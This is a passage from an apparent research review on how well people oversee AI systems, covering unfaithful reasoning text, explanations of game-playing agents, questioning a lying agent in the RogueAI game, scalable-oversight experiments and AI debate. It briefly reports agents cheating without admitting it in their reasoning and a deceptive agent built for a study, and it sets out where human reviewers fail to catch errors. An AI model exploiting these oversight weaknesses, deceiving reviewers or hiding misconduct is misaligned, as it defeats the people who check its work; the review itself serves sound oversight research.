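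An AI's reasoning can also lead people to rely less on what they know themselves. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a crucial piece of information that they knew the AI system lacked. They agreed with the system in 77.3% of their final decisions when it gave no reasoning, 81.3% when it gave brief reasoning and 81.7% when it gave extensive reasoning. The increase is small, and almost the same for brief and extensive reasoning, but the reasoning should not have changed how participants weighed the information the system lacked.

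### Reasoning text may not reflect what produced the action

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer or action. A language model's text can read like a person's explanation of a decision without describing the steps that led to the model's answer or action. Readers tend to assume the text is faithful because people often explain their decisions by describing how they made them.

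*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier step a reasoning step depends on. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved 15 school arithmetic problems. The researchers then deleted one sentence from the reasoning, kept everything else, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one. The models ran with a setting that removes random variation, so only the deletion could have caused the change.

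In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to calculate the total distance. Its reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The model wrote this because of an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that earlier sentence, it started to write something else. Most readers would probably trace the statement about distance to a different sentence, which restates the problem and gives the same distance.

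Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions, choosing each answer from four earlier sentences. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific background or experience with AI did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on a question. On half of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. For Qwen-3's reasoning, the average score was 21%, so people's intuitions may have been worse than guessing.

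Reading reasoning text can still be useful. Deleting a sentence may change nothing because the model can get the same fact from elsewhere, as it could with the length of James's sprints. A reader can also recognise a false statement without knowing which later sentences depend on it. But the participants could not work out which sentences led to which others, so a reviewer can't rely much on the text to decide why an agent acted, such as whether it deleted a test by mistake or to hide a failure.

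Reasoning text can also leave out signs of trouble that exist inside the model. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared what models wrote with their internal numerical activity. The models' stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 when their reasoning was correct and 4.55 when it was wrong, so readers could learn little from it. A simple program trained to tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning using the internal activity scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used surface features of the text scored only 0.59. A careful reader could beat that second score by checking the facts and arithmetic, but not by judging how sure the model sounds.

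Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users of their commercial products a summary of the reasoning text instead of the original. A summary may omit the one sentence that would have alerted a reviewer.

Reviewers should therefore give more weight to an agent's admissions of misconduct than to the absence of admissions. If an agent writes that it deleted a test, the reviewer can check that claim against the trace. Reasoning text that mentions nothing improper is very weak evidence that the agent behaved well, since AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning.

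### Long reasoning

Even when reasoning text contains useful information, the reviewer has to find it. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who each examined one example that contained errors. Several said reasoning text was too long and lacked a summary. They struggled to connect conclusions to premises when the model corrected itself or returned to an abandoned idea. They checked claims against their own knowledge or searched the web.

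The researchers then built a tool called ReasonDiag, which divides reasoning into steps, marks possible errors and draws lines between each step and the steps that rely on it. They interviewed 16 people after each had used it on two examples. In one, a model had to find how many times a New York Yankees player batted in 1977. A doctoral student in machine learning, who did not know the subject, noticed that the model had first recalled some statistics with the words "but I'm not sure". In later steps, the model treated the same statistics as established, although it had found no new evidence.

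A lay reviewer could learn to look for this pattern, because it requires no knowledge of baseball. The other example, a calculation with 97 reasoning steps, required more of the reviewer. A mathematics student traced the marked errors to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there.

Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating faulty steps, but the researchers did not compare how many errors people found with the tool and with plain text. The automatic checker also marked many correct steps as errors, often because it had misjudged an earlier step on which they relied. Good ratings are weak evidence that a tool works, since the list of requirements tested with Magentic-UI made people more confident in their wrong verdicts without helping them catch more errors.

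### Three ways to explain a game-playing agent

Studies of game-playing agents test more directly whether an explanation helps people recognise a defective agent. These agents learn through reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties for the results. They do not write out their reasoning, so researchers have to produce explanations for them.

A saliency map is a picture of the game in which the areas that most affected the agent's choice are brighter. Researchers can make one by changing part of the scene, such as a tank's health, and measuring how much the agent's calculations change.

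Reward bars show how much of each type of reward the agent predicts it will gain or lose from each available action. One bar might represent points for destroying an enemy fort and another the penalty for damaging a friendly one. Comparing the bars for two actions shows what made the agent prefer one.

A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the situation that would have made the agent act differently. For instance, if an agent in Pacman takes a long route to a pill, the explanation might show the same scene without a nearby ghost, where the agent would have taken the short route. This suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost and had not simply missed the shorter path.

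*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested saliency maps and reward bars with 124 people at a US university. The study excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, although 78% of participants had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games. The agent controlled a tank and chose which of four objects to attack. Participants saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did, along with their assigned explanation, if any. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions.

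Participants who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. But the explanations did not make people reliably better at predicting the agent's next move, and no group improved over the session. At three of the decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. Some participants said they had too much information to combine. Those with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

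The agent also had a defect that the researchers had not planted. During training, it had sometimes attacked its own side at random and received penalties. It no longer did this, but it still predicted large penalties for harming friends, even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all of them had seen reward bars. The bars made the defect visible by displaying the mistaken prediction, but only about one in eight of the people who saw them noticed it.

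### Finding an agent that cannot see its own ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) asked people to find a defective agent. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at rows of descending aliens. They made one agent defective by hiding the part of the screen that contained its ship.

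Olson and colleagues chose an agent that could not see its own ship because this defect was hard to notice in its play. The agent scored about as well as the normal one. They had first tried hiding other parts of the screen, but an agent that could not see bullets spent most of its time under the barriers, and one that could see only half the screen stayed in that half.

Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning took part, about half of them undergraduates and the rest from the local community. They played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. The researchers told them that one agent had malfunctioning sensors and asked which agent it was and which object it could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

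Participants then examined 20 moments from the videos, ten for each agent. Each moment came with an altered scene in which the agent would supposedly have acted differently, and coloured marks showed what had changed. For each moment, participants recorded which objects they thought the agent was focusing on. They then saw a chart of their answers for each agent and answered the original questions again.

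The two groups of 30 differed in where the altered scenes came from. For one group, a neural network generated a scene as close as possible to the original. The other group saw the nearest match from 25 million recorded images of the game.

| | Generated scenes | Recorded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the defective agent after the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Chose the defective agent after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
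| Named the hidden object after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

No one in either group had correctly named the hidden object from the videos alone. The fall from 63% to 47% with recorded scenes could be due to chance, so it does not show that those scenes did harm. But practice is unlikely to explain the improvement in the group shown generated scenes, since the group shown recorded scenes had the same practice and did not improve.

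The generated scenes worked because they differed little from the originals. When the network altered a scene for the defective agent, it never moved the ship, which the agent could not see. After ten examples, participants could notice that the ship was the only thing that never changed. Recorded scenes were real images from the game, but they often differed from the originals in many ways at once. They might contain extra aliens or show the ship in another position, which hid this pattern.

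*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) later tested the accuracy of the generated scenes by giving them back to the agents and checking whether each agent chose the action that the explanation had indicated. The normal agent did so only 18% of the time, and the defective one 17%. Most of the explanations that helped people find the defect were therefore wrong about what the agent would have done. Huber and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped anyway because they left irrelevant objects unchanged. That is enough to reveal an object that the agent cannot see, but finding other defects would require explanations that accurately show how a change affects the agent.

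The task was also much easier than ordinary reviewing. Participants knew that exactly one of two agents was defective and that the fault was in what it could see, and they had only four objects to choose from. A reviewer with one agent and no list of possible faults would presumably do worse.

### Whether later studies changed the picture

Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual explanations help people understand an agent's strategy. They trained three Pacman agents, rewarding one for the usual game points, one for eating power pills and one for avoiding ghosts. Crowdworkers tried to identify the object that mattered most to each agent. They averaged 0.80 out of three points without explanations, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with a new method that changed the agent's action more often.

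This understanding did not help them choose the better agent for scoring points or for surviving. That choice also required knowledge of the game, such as whether an agent that lives longer will score more. The gain in understanding may also be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group but kept only 23 in the best-scoring group, partly because they excluded anyone who had not looked at the explanations.

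*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) tested whether people could learn from an agent's failures. The agent drove a car on a simulated highway and sometimes crashed. For each crash, the ACTER method searched for a slightly different series of actions that would have avoided it. Sixty crowdworkers studied ten crashes with explanations, then judged nine new crashes without explanations. They had to identify which action to change and what the agent should have done instead.

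Half the participants had seen ACTER's full explanations. The other half had seen explanations that identified the action responsible for the crash but gave no alternative. The first group identified the right action in 42.6% of the test cases, and the second in 42.2%. The first group found a way to prevent the crash in 17.0% of cases, and the second in 18.5%. The group with full explanations still reported more confidence in their understanding and rated the explanations more useful.

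Adding an alternative action to the explanations gave no measurable benefit. These figures do not show that the explanations themselves were useless, because no group studied the crashes without one. The task also differed from the Space Invaders experiment, where one defect affected every example and participants gave their verdict straight after studying the explanations. Participants in the driving study had to draw a general lesson from separate crashes and apply it to new ones.

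*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result. The researchers trained an agent to make coffee in a game, always in a fixed layout. They then removed, moved or blocked an object, which caused the agent to fail.

Seventy crowdworkers saw a video and four still images from each of four agent failures, and tried to identify what had changed by choosing an object and a verb phrase from two lists. For 37 of them, a second image beside each still showed the surroundings in which the agent would have acted correctly. These participants found the cause in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for the other 33 and about 6% expected from guessing. They took no longer than the others and found the task less demanding.

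The benefit of the extra images depended on what the researchers changed. When they moved an object that the agent needed, 86% of participants with the images found the cause, compared with 33% of those without them. When they removed an object that the recipe did not require, 27% found the cause with the images and 3% without them.

This trial adds strong evidence that explanations can help non-experts, but it is consistent with the earlier results. Like the generated Space Invaders scenes, the extra images let people find a fault by comparing two pictures. The researchers had deliberately made the agent unable to cope with change, and the correct image closely resembled the layout it had trained in. Reviewers would not have such a clear standard for comparison if the agent had worked in many different places.

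In the trial, trust also rose among participants who saw the extra images, even though they had watched the agent fail every time. The increase may partly reflect trust in the more informative error reports. But if participants also came to trust the agent itself more, an explanation can help reviewers diagnose a failure and still leave them too willing to rely on the agent next time.

Reviewers might also search for revealing behaviour themselves instead of relying on examples chosen by someone else. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool for finding video clips of an agent that match a description. A user might request clips in which a car starts in the top lane behind another car and ends in the bottom lane. After about ten minutes of training, 40 crowdworkers took a six-question test on how these searches work. On four of the questions,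 about 90% answered correctly. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring a condition on what happened between the start and the end.

This shows that lay people can learn to use the tool, but it doesn't show that they can use it to find an agent's faults. *ASQ-IT* (2023) describes a fault-finding study that recruited 13 people who had taken at least one AI course, because the researchers considered the task fairly complex. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), experts also did the fault-finding, by inspecting the branching future moves that a strategy-game agent had considered. When a tool requires users to decide where to look, they still need some idea of what could be wrong.

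### When an explanation exposes a defect

A reviewer can find a defect from an explanation only if the explanation would look different in a faulty run and the reviewer can see the difference. The Space Invaders scenes and the coffee images met both conditions. In the Space Invaders scenes, the ship would sometimes have moved if the agent had been able to see it. An argument for an exam answer fails the first condition, because a language model can write a plausible case for an answer whether it is right or wrong. Such an argument can change how often people accept answers without helping them tell which ones are wrong.

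Whether reasoning text meets these conditions depends on the fault and the reader. Anyone who reads closely may notice a contradiction. A reader can spot an invented detail by comparing the text with the original material, and an omission by knowing what should be there. Links to sources can help with invented details, unless the reviewer treats the link itself as proof. In a short review of earlier experiments, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they provide weak support.

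Reviewers who have to fix a problem need to know what caused it as well as which action failed. In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), any explanation helped people identify the failed action in an automated system's plan, but only explanations that also described the relevant surroundings helped them find a solution. For example, a lay reviewer can identify the failed action from "the robot could not pick up the cup", but adding "because a box was in the way" also suggests what to do.

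People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it works. Satisfaction and performance rose together in the coffee trial, but in the driving study confidence rose without any improvement in performance. In the Pacman study, people understood the agents better with the new explanations but were no more satisfied than those who had none. An organisation can test whether explanations help its reviewers by giving them to only some reviewers and comparing how well the two groups find planted faults.

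The method behind the Space Invaders result could also apply to language-model agents, although none of these studies tried it. For example, to help a lay reviewer check whether a shopping agent respects the customer's budget, a technician could halve the budget and rerun the agent, several times if its choices vary. If the agent keeps choosing the same expensive product, the reviewer can see that something is wrong without reading the agent's reasons.

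## Questioning an agent and checking its claims

A reviewer who can question an AI system, or look up what it says, doesn't have to rely on what a trace or an explanation shows. In experiments so far, these options helped less than one might expect. People did best when they could compare the system's answers with something outside the conversation, and some would have scored higher by accepting everything the system told them.

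### Picking the deceiver out of two agents

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which visitors to a science festival in Italy used a shared computer to question two AI agents about a crime. In one of its three stories, someone had sent an insulting email from the festival's account, and the suspects were two chatbots that handled its communications. One agent was instructed always to tell the truth. The other, the culprit, was allowed to lie but did not have to. Both were instructed to persuade the player to shut down the other agent. Players could ask each agent four questions before choosing between them.

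Over three days, players finished 415 games and picked the deceiver in 235 of them, or 56.6% (95% confidence interval about 52% to 61%). Guessing would give 50%. Players who asked all eight questions did no better, at 56.4%. Players scored 46.7% in a story where the deceiver also had to impersonate a superhero and 59.9% in the email story, but this difference could be due to chance.

Candussio and colleagues then trained a simple statistical program to pick the deceiver from the style of the two agents' answers, and it was right in 75.6% of games. The most useful sign was how often an agent answered with a question, which the deceiver did three times as often as the truthful agent. The deceiver also used a hedge such as "perhaps" in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful agent. Its answers were slightly shorter, averaging 71 words instead of 75. Picking the agent that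 used fewer words would have identified the deceiver 60.8% of the time.

Players seem to have overlooked these signs because they concentrated on what the agents claimed. In about 65% of games, they asked both agents many of the same questions, and in 43% they asked about details of the story, such as times or access logs. Neither approach was associated with better results. Both agents knew the basic facts of the case, and the players had no logs of their own to check the answers against. In 37% of games, players accused an agent directly. They were right in 50.6% of those games and 60.2% of the others. That gap could also be due to chance, but an accusation gives a deceiver an opportunity to make a convincing denial.

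The program had two advantages over the players. It learned from hundreds of games labeled with the deceiver's identity, while most players probably had no such practice. The deceiver was also instructed to change the subject if the player asked how it had sent the email, so some of its evasiveness was scripted. A reviewer who learned to distrust agents that answer with a question might miss a deceiver with different instructions, and might also suspect an honest agent that was only asking for clarification.

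### How well people detect human lies

People are not much better at detecting lies told by other people. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without aids or training, whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time. They judged 47% of the lies and 39% of the true statements to be lies, a difference of only eight percentage points.

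The festival players had a slightly easier task, because they knew that exactly one of the two agents was deceptive. A standard conversion from signal detection theory suggests that a person with Bond and DePaulo's rates would pick the liar from such a pair about 56% of the time. The players did almost the same, at 56.6%, even though they could ask questions.

Professional experience does not seem to help much in detecting deception. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* cites average scores of 54.5% for groups such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, and 53.3% for novices.

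Telling people what to look for may help a little. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere et al., 2023) reports nine studies in which people who followed their intuition did no better than chance, while people who judged only how detailed a statement was could tell lies from truths. The gain can be small. In one of the nine studies, people who used detail alone were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who used four cues, according to Zickfeld and Elbæk's *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*. In *I Told You So!*, knowledge of accurate cues was associated with slightly better recognition of truths but not of lies.

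*I Told You So!* suggests that a more promising approach is to ask questions whose answers the interviewer can check against independent evidence. The festival players had no such evidence, but someone reviewing an agent often has some. If the agent says it ran the tests, the reviewer can ask which ones and look for them in the trace.

### Getting good answers from an unreliable model

A model can also be wrong without any instruction to deceive. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could get right answers from a model that often gave wrong ones. They hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and assigned five to each of two tests. One test used exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other asked about short stories of around 5,000 words and allowed five minutes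 per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could chat freely with the model before choosing one of four answers.

| | Exam questions | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, direct question | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

In both tests, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the best prompting method. Some participants asked the model for individual facts before asking it the whole question. Others asked about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time so that earlier replies could not influence the next one. For the short stories, participants asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched for it in the text, which let them check the model's claim against a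 source the model had not produced.

The results come from only eight people. In each test, Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant who did far better than the others without help, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. Sandwiching calls for such exclusions, but they also make it harder to see cases where the model is no help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which reviewers of real work seldom do. This feedback could have taught them which techniques worked, but their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the test.

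Participants also became too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, which was higher than their accuracy. When the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues presented the chat method as a simple starting point and considered the results too weak to justify using it for high-stakes decisions.

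### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Participants could have achieved much of this gain without questioning the model well. On the exam questions, Recchia and colleagues counted an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a repeat with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning had been exposing the model's errors, one might expect longer conversations to lead to right answers more often.

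Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. A rough calculation shows how well they could have scored this way. Suppose they knew the answers to 43 of every 100 exam questions. If they guessed among the four options on the other 57, they would score about 57%, as people without the model did. If they instead accepted the model's answers to those 57 questions, and it was right on 57% of them, they would score about 76%. The participants who had the model scored 75.4%.

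The calculation probably overestimates how well the strategy works, because questions that are hard for people are likely to be harder for the model too. Some of the real gain may therefore have come from good questioning. Conversation length is not conclusive evidence either, since people may talk longer about questions they find difficult. In the short-story test, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy, and participants who had not read the story had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

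This strategy gives no oversight of a stronger model. It works because people can correctly answer some questions that the model gets wrong, and a stronger model would get more of those right by itself. On the other questions, people defer to the model and nobody checks its answers.

### Questioning a model on unfamiliar subjects

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues made this strategy harder to use by choosing subjects that few participants would know. They recruited 192 crowdworkers through Prolific and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Their first guesses were right 55% of the time.

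They then questioned GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. They spent about seven minutes on each question and could not use the web. Their instructions included the techniques that had seemed to help Bowman and colleagues' participants. Half of the participants first read two arguments from the model, one for each answer.

The model alone scored 75%. Participants who had not seen the arguments scored 69%, and this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Those who had seen them scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model's score. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much their accuracy improved.

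The published figures show how questioning the model could make the results worse. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Participants got 72 of these questions right, a hit rate of 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also failed to accept about 103 of the model's 576 right answers, a false alarm rate of about 18%. Participants could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. But the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so they lost more right answers (about 103) than they gained (72).

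Not all of the 72 successes came from good questioning. In 20 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one beforehand. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. Most of the remaining 12 involved slips or conversations that yielded nothing useful.

Participants who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result is only tentative, but Palod and colleagues found a similar tendency with two-sided explanations. Debates with several rounds extend this idea.

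Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if the model became more accurate by imitating their way of questioning. Knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect, and nobody earned it. One participant came close, with long exchanges that raised the model's accuracy on a set of similar questions from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think these exchanges worked by giving the model more chances to correct itself. They also warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that was consistently mistaken or good at deception.

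### Twenty minutes of research per question

For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork, all of whom had already completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, for $17.50 per question. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They then did about 20 minutes of online research, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

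GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others. In the first wave of participants, those with the questions did slightly worse (72% against 74%), but this did not recur in the second wave.

Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

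The participants were better educated than many lay reviewers. Of the 116 people in the three groups, 88 had a university degree, 16 had professional experience in medicine and 10 in law. Reviewers with less education would probably not have done better in the same time.

### How research raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But after researching a wrong answer, people more often became surer of it than turned against it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias.

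A wrong answer can contain many true statements. In a question about evidence law, for example, a model may describe the rules correctly but apply the wrong one. A participant who looks up the rules will find the descriptions accurate and may take this as support for the model's conclusion. One participant found that a piece of evidence met several exceptions to the rule against hearsay, saw nothing in favour of the other answer and became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answer. Another reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

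If research exposes some errors, even an unbiased person should become a little more confident in an answer after a search that finds none. How much more confident depends on how often the search would have exposed a real error, which is probably not often for a layperson with 20 minutes and no training in surgery.

The first wave's rules may have made the results worse by requiring participants who finished early to spend the rest of the 20 minutes checking claims in GPT-4's answer. In the second wave, Recchia and colleagues dropped this rule and offered a $15 bonus for each right answer, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

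Many of GPT-4's research questions failed to direct people to the weak points in its answers. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, a subject expert judged which of its six suggested research questions would be likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Only 28 of the 72 suggestions (39%) met this standard, with 10 of 18 doing so in surgery and 4 of 18 in Lojban. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, an average of only 55% did.

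One likely reason is that the suggestions came from the same model that had made the mistake. If GPT-4 did not know about an exception to a legal rule, it was unlikely to suggest looking for one. The experts found at least one useful suggestion in every set, but participants could not tell which one it was, and in 20 minutes they could spend only about three minutes on each. One participant described checking whether the research for each suggestion agreed with the AI's answer. It did, which made the participant more confident in a wrong answer.

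### Deference as the standard to beat

Recchia and colleagues recommend that tests of oversight include a comparison with simply accepting the model's answers. They knew of no published test in which an oversight method for human judges had worked better than showing the judges the answer a leading model had chosen. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

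In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people used a model's advice to judge whether statements were deceptive. They scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the model alone scored 0.90.

However, someone who accepts every answer catches none of the wrong ones. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants rejected about 103 right answers and corrected 72 wrong ones. Leaving aside the time it took, their checking was worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer would do more than about one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For an agent that might delete files or send out passwords, that ratio could be far higher. An organisation should therefore compare its reviewers with someone who accepts every answer, looking at the harm done by errors as well as at accuracy.

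People can also be more accurate than they would be if they simply accepted the model's answers, when the facts are easy to look up. In *CANDY* (2025), people at four levels of education checked possible misinformation in Chinese. On the more recent claims, the model alone scored 71%. People with web access scored 72.3% to 82.0%, depending on their education, and those with both the model and the web scored 76.7% to 86.7%. A layperson can probably find reliable information about a news story more easily than about a surgical question.

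Recchia and colleagues also caution that little can be inferred from their results about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple methods, on questions with two possible answers, and the research guidance in the second experiment was mediocre. They say that confirmation bias may be weaker with better methods or expert judges. Their participants checked answers to exam-style questions, whereas an agent's reviewer can often compare its claims with a record of what it did.

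### Directing the checks

A reviewer with limited time needs to know where to look. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking AI-generated answers against a document: the full text, relevant passages retrieved by a search tool, and a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full text, with results of similar quality. The explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate.

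Showing people how uncertain a model is may also help them decide what to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw a rating of the model's uncertainty about its whole answer reported searching the web for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. There was no significant difference among participants who saw no uncertainty display or among those who saw uncertainty marked piece by piece within the text. This suggests that some displays can direct effort towards wrong answers, but extra searching doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

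Reviewers may also do better if they think about the task before reading the agent's report. Bowman and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which people working with AI did worse if they saw its answer and reasons before trying the problem themselves. A quick first estimate is probably not enough, since Recchia and colleagues' participants gave one and still became more confident in wrong answers. Before opening the report, a reviewer could instead list evidence that would show the task had failed, such as a missing test or a payment to the wrong account, and then search the trace for it.

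## Judging a debate between two AI systems

People who check an AI system's answer alone often look in the wrong place. In a debate, a second AI system has a reason to find the weak point and show it to them. Debate has helped human judges most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges had not read. In a test without such a text, lay judges chose the right answer from two options only 58% of the time.

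### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. Two AI debaters answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

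"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a debate about where to go on holiday. The first debater suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading early might choose wrongly, because each statement adds a fact the judge may not have considered. The debate ends when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

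Debates can stay short because they follow a single line of disagreement. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps. One states the result after 500 steps, and the other says whether the error comes before or after that point. They then divide the disputed half in the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about one step, which the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues also proved that a debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if the debaters are perfect and the judge is a fast, error-free program. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge that only checks one proposed answer can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions come with evidence that is quick to check.

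The proof doesn't show that debate works with human judges, because they make mistakes. To argue that it does, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The idea is that a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. They say that only experiments can establish where the claim holds.

An AI system arguing without an opponent can be as persuasive for a false claim as for a true one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked with a single AI system that argued for either a true or a false claim. When people were unsure of the answer, it was equally persuasive in both cases. False claims did relatively worse only when people were already confident of the truth. Adding an opponent does not guarantee that the correct answer wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling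 Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that on vague questions, such as which restaurant to visit, misleading arguments may allow a compelling lie to beat the correct answer.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Several experiments asked human judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a short story. In the earliest ones, people wrote the arguments. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that short quotations from the story improved accuracy but that adding one argument for each answer did not. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counterarguments, but the arguments still did not help. The judges in that experiment were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of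 a larger group, and they had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed the design by hiding the story from the judges. The debaters could read all of it and quote short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with AI debaters.

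| Experiment | Who argued | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debaters had more to contribute when the story was hidden from the judges. Judges who could look at it were already right three-quarters of the time, while the others had to learn everything from the debaters. The marked quotations also gave judges facts that neither side could invent. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would be unable to tell.

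With human debaters, Michael and colleagues' judges did better in debates than in consultancies even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8%. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still leave out the passage that settles the question, but in a debate the opponent can supply it. Judges failed to get the key evidence from the consultant in 13 of the 25 consultancies they got wrong. Seeing both sides may account for part of the benefit, since Recchia and colleagues cite a study in which separate arguments for each answer were the strongest alternative to debate.

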